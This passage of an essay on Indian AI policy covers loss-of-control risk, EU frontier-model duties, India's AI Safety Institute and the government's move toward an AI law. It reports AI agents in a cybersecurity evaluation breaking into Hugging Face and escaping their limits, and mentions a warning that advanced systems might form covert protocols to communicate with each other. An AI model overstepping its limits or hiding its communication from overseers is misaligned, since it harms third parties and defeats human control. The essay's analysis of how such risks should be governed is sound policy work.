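Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are much harder to check than Samagra Vedika. Samagra Vedika does one job, and officials can discover its mistakes by visiting a family's home. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and search a network for weaknesses, and the worst harm it could do may be a kind nobody has seen yet.

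### Loss of control in the Guidelines

The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by MeitY's committee, list loss of control over AI systems as one of six categories of risk and warn that it could disrupt public order and safety. They add that advanced systems might create "covert protocols" for communicating with each other, and that autonomous AI agents may force governments to rethink how they regulate AI.

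The committee's main remedy for loss of control is human oversight at critical decision points, so that a person can override an output before it causes harm. Some systems, such as high-speed share-trading programs, work too fast for this. For these, the committee suggests circuit breakers, automated checks or built-in limits. A circuit breaker might, for example, halt a trading program once its losses passed a set amount. In critical sectors, the committee also wants regular monitoring and testing, audit trails and reporting protocols. It recommends that authorities "require" safeguards against loss of control, a stronger verb than it uses for most measures. But the Guidelines are not binding, and the action plan has no item on loss of control.

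Most of these safeguards apply to particular uses of AI, such as in trading programs or power grids, because the committee's general approach is to govern applications through each sector's regulator and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". This suits many harms, since a model that is harmless in a translation app could be dangerous in a power station, but it works less well when the danger arises before anyone uses the model.

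In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. If an Indian laboratory had run the same test, no sector regulator would clearly have been responsible for checking its safeguards beforehand, because the agents were not working for a bank, a hospital or a telecom company.

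### What Europe requires of developers

The EU AI Act places duties on developers of the most powerful models, in addition to its rules for high-risk uses such as welfare. Article 51, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has the capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The developer can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold and change the threshold itself.

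In the Act, systemic risk means large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health or security. The Indian committee uses the same term for disruptions to the AI industry, such as market concentration and geopolitical instability.

Under Articles 52 and 55, a developer whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and cyberattack. Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, but those that don't follow it must still meet the duties. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is the same as for breaching the high-risk duties.

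No general Indian rule imposes duties on frontier developers comparable to the European ones. The European threshold is crude, because the amount of computing used in training indicates a model's size better than its danger, but a company can calculate that amount before the model has harmed anyone. The European duties mainly concern models that companies place on the European market, so they might not cover a test of a model that its developer has not released.

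### Testing and voluntary commitments in India

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) is India's closest equivalent to a frontier AI regulator. The committee wants it to test AI systems for risk, draft standards, forecast AI's effects and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. But the institute can only advise, unlike the EU's AI Office, which has legal powers under the AI Act (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

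So far the institute's published work has mostly concerned tools and research. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) describes a hub-and-spoke network that connects universities, startups, industry and government bodies. Nadkarni (2026), in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, summarises the progress the government reported to parliament in July on its wider programme for safe AI. The government was supporting 13 projects in areas such as bias mitigation, explainability, deepfake detection and risk assessment. The summary mentions no test of a frontier model before release.

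The Hindustan Times opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) appeared on 1 October, although the government already considered the institute established. The article describes safety institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it. By that definition, the headline is harsh but understandable.

CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, did get access to a restricted frontier model. By November, it was using Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, to look for flaws in software. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that the agency worked with limited data in an isolated environment. These experiments could make Indian software safer, but assessing the model's own dangers would need different tests.

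India had a chance to seek promises from frontier developers when it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Leading foreign and Indian companies endorsed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. Better testing in Indian languages could prevent many everyday errors, but neither promise deals with loss of control. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, complained that delegates had discussed this danger urgently in the corridors but left it out of the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the promises would lead to binding international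 agreements.

### Harm that nobody has recorded

The committee wants India to base its risk framework on empirical evidence of harm. This can work for harms that are common and limited in size, such as deepfakes, which had many victims before the government made its rules in February 2026. Those cases helped show what the rules should cover. The approach may not work for rare and very large harms, because the first recorded case could be a disaster.

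In an invented example, a safeguard for a frontier model costs 5 units a year and removes a 0.1% yearly chance of a disaster that would cost 10,000 units. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of 10 units a year, twice what it costs, so the regulator should require it. The third sutra, as a tie-breaker, does not apply because the two options are not equal.

If the yearly chance is only 0.01%, the expected loss falls to 1 unit, and the safeguard costs five times as much as it saves. The regulator should do without the safeguard, and again doesn't need the sutra to decide this. The options are equal only if the chance is exactly 0.05%.

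Two people can therefore agree on the cost of the safeguard and the size of the disaster and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about the probability. The sutra does not give this probability, and an incident database would not reveal it in advance. If the yearly probability is 0.1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99%. If it is 0.01%, the chance is about 99.9%. The regulator would therefore learn almost nothing from ten years without a disaster about which figure was right. Even at the higher figure, it would take about 3,000 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster.

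The regulator can still make a reasonable decision. If the two figures seem equally likely, the average chance is 0.055% and the expected loss is 5.5 units, so the safeguard is just worth its cost. A regulator who counts only recorded harm in effect sets the chance at zero and rejects the safeguard. Real decisions are more complicated because safeguards seldom remove a whole risk, but a country that could not recover from the disaster might sensibly pay more than the expected loss to avoid it.

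Near misses and tests of dangerous abilities offer better evidence of risk than years without a disaster. The break-in at Hugging Face gives regulators reason to raise their estimate of how often agents will escape their limits, though it does not reveal the chance of a catastrophe. The Guidelines are inconsistent about whether the planned database would include such cases. The main text uses the OECD's definition, under which an AI incident must lead to a specific harm. The glossary also includes malfunctions that only "potentially" cause harm, which makes its definition much more useful for rare disasters.

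### Reasons for India to hold back

One reason for India to be cautious about frontier rules is that foreign companies build the leading models. The United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, according to Nolan. An Indian law could not easily stop a company from training a dangerous model in California. It could set conditions for offering the model in India, but the company might then keep it out of the country.

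That would matter because India wants these models. IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) reported in July that the government was negotiating with Anthropic and the American authorities for access to Mythos, and that US export restrictions were a major obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In was using other models with an estimated 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities.

This is a good argument against strict conditions that only India imposes, but a weaker one against a duty to report test results. Europe also relies heavily on foreign models but regulates them anyway. Anthropic said in February that India was its second-largest market, so the company would have a reason to accept a modest requirement. India could also ask for the results that developers already prepare for the EU, which would add little to their costs.

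Limited regulatory capacity is a more serious difficulty. The committee admits that Indian officials often lack the technical grounding to evaluate the AI they buy, and frontier models are even harder to assess. Making developers do the testing would save the state money, but officials would still have to recognise a bad test. This is a reason to give the AISI more staff and a right to see test results first, and the power to approve models only afterwards.

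Delay also harms development, as Matthan argued. How much a frontier rule would add to this harm depends on whom it covers. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's Economic Survey of January 2026, argues that India lacks the capital, computing power and energy to justify pursuing scale for its own sake, and recommends building AI from the bottom up for particular sectors. If Indian companies follow this advice, few would cross a threshold like Europe's, and a rule for the largest models would have little direct effect on them. Indian users could still lose out if foreign companies delayed their releases. A bank waiting for a tool that finds security flaws, for example, would remain exposed to attackers who already have one.

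The Reserve Bank has shown that a sector regulator can act on frontier AI risk without a new law. In early June it gave banks and other companies it supervises until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of the gaps in their preparations for cyber risks from frontier AI, according to an earlier column by Nadkarni. The central bank, whose own committee had written the "innovation over restraint" sentence ten months earlier, asked about future attacks as well as existing weaknesses. The request is a sensible use of the application-based approach, but it can only make banks better prepared and places no duty on the companies that build the models.

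### How the government changed its position

In December 2025 the government was still telling parliament that India did not need a separate AI law. Its first major step in 2026 was administrative and did not itself change that position. On 13 April MeitY announced the AI Governance and Economic Group, which NeGD's *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group* describes as the central body for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The committee had recommended such a group, chaired by the principal scientific adviser. Instead the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, became chair and the adviser joined as a member alongside economic and security officials, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

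That change began in June, when Vaishnaw said India needed a new law because the world of AI was very different from the world of 2000, when parliament passed the IT Act. exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook, says Vaishnaw* (2026) reports that he still wanted innovation to continue while citizens stayed safe.

S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, went further on 3 July. He said that rules under existing laws had dealt adequately with the first concerns about AI, but that "we may need to make a new law". *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) links the remark to new threats, including those to cybersecurity. DT Next reported Krishnan as saying that officials could prepare a draft, but that he could not comment on when legislation would come out. According to Nadkarni, he announced on 9 July that the ministry would begin discussions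 with interested groups and start drafting.

Ten days later, Prokerala's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026) quoted Krishnan's clearest explanation. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation, but "today they're regulating access to certain frontier models". He took this as a sign of how far opinion had moved. He wanted "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow", without stifling innovation, and expected the work to take some time.

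On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He called safety the paper's most important subject and spoke at length about deepfakes. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports that he expected industry to take primary responsibility for dealing with AI's risks and wanted to combine law with technical measures. On 23 October he said AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation, and that human oversight should extend across AI systems and their uses. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) notes that he did not explain what had prompted the change.

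The ministry did not publish the consultation paper that month. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry gave these developments as its reason for the delay. The newspaper also mentioned global concerns about AI and encryption as context, but did not report that the ministry had cited them. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), saying they had restricted access to their findings. The timing makes a connection plausible, but it does not show that the statement caused the delay.

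Officials attributed their change of position to an outdated IT Act, evolving threats and a shift in international opinion. The summer's incidents with AI agents may have strengthened their view, and Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reports that these incidents renewed the Indian debate about binding oversight and independent testing. But the incidents cannot have started the change, because Vaishnaw called for a law in June and the break-in at Hugging Face happened in July. Concern about Mythos could have come earlier, since a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank confirmed on 5 June that models of its class already had the government's attention. However, neither Vaishnaw nor Krishnan is on record naming Mythos as the reason for a law.

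### Whether a law would abandon the sutra

A law would not by itself contradict the third sutra, and the committee had left room for one. If ministers now think the risks are greater, they can support legislation without giving up the principle. Vaishnaw and Krishnan have continued to promise that regulation will not stop innovation.

But the government has moved faster than the committee planned. The action plan left new laws for the long term, after voluntary measures and incident reports would have supplied evidence for binding rules. Vaishnaw called for a law seven months after the Guidelines came out. He and Krishnan relied more on how the technology was changing, and neither based the case on the kind of evidence the plan called for. Their argument is hard to reconcile with a strict demand for empirical evidence of harm, but it fits the committee's advice to review the rules as AI develops.

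A law that mainly dealt with deepfakes and platform liability would continue India's approach under the IT Act. Requiring developers to test frontier models before release would instead regulate the technology itself, which the committee generally wanted to avoid. Vaishnaw's emphasis on deepfakes in October suggests the narrower kind of law, while the July report in Prokerala said policymakers wanted to address the risks of frontier models. Without the consultation paper, nobody outside the government can tell which kind it will propose.

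Some proposals are much broader. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) responded to the agent incidents by calling for independent checks of AI systems and rules that give different users different levels of access. B. Ravindran is probably the professor who chaired the Guidelines committee. If so, he was recommending stronger controls on frontier AI less than a year after the Guidelines came out.

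The government may also restrain frontier AI by influencing which suppliers critical sectors choose. In November, Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported that the government might ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. This could make India less dependent on companies and governments that can withdraw access. It would not necessarily make the AI safer, because an Indian model can also fail or escape its limits, and might be worse at finding the flaws that attackers exploit.

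The delay to the consultation paper also affects the balance between innovation and restraint. The government wants a law partly because AI is advancing, and it is now taking longer over one for the same reason. A short delay could produce better rules, particularly if the first draft had missed an important new risk. But companies can go on releasing frontier models in the meantime, and AI will probably advance further before any paper is ready.
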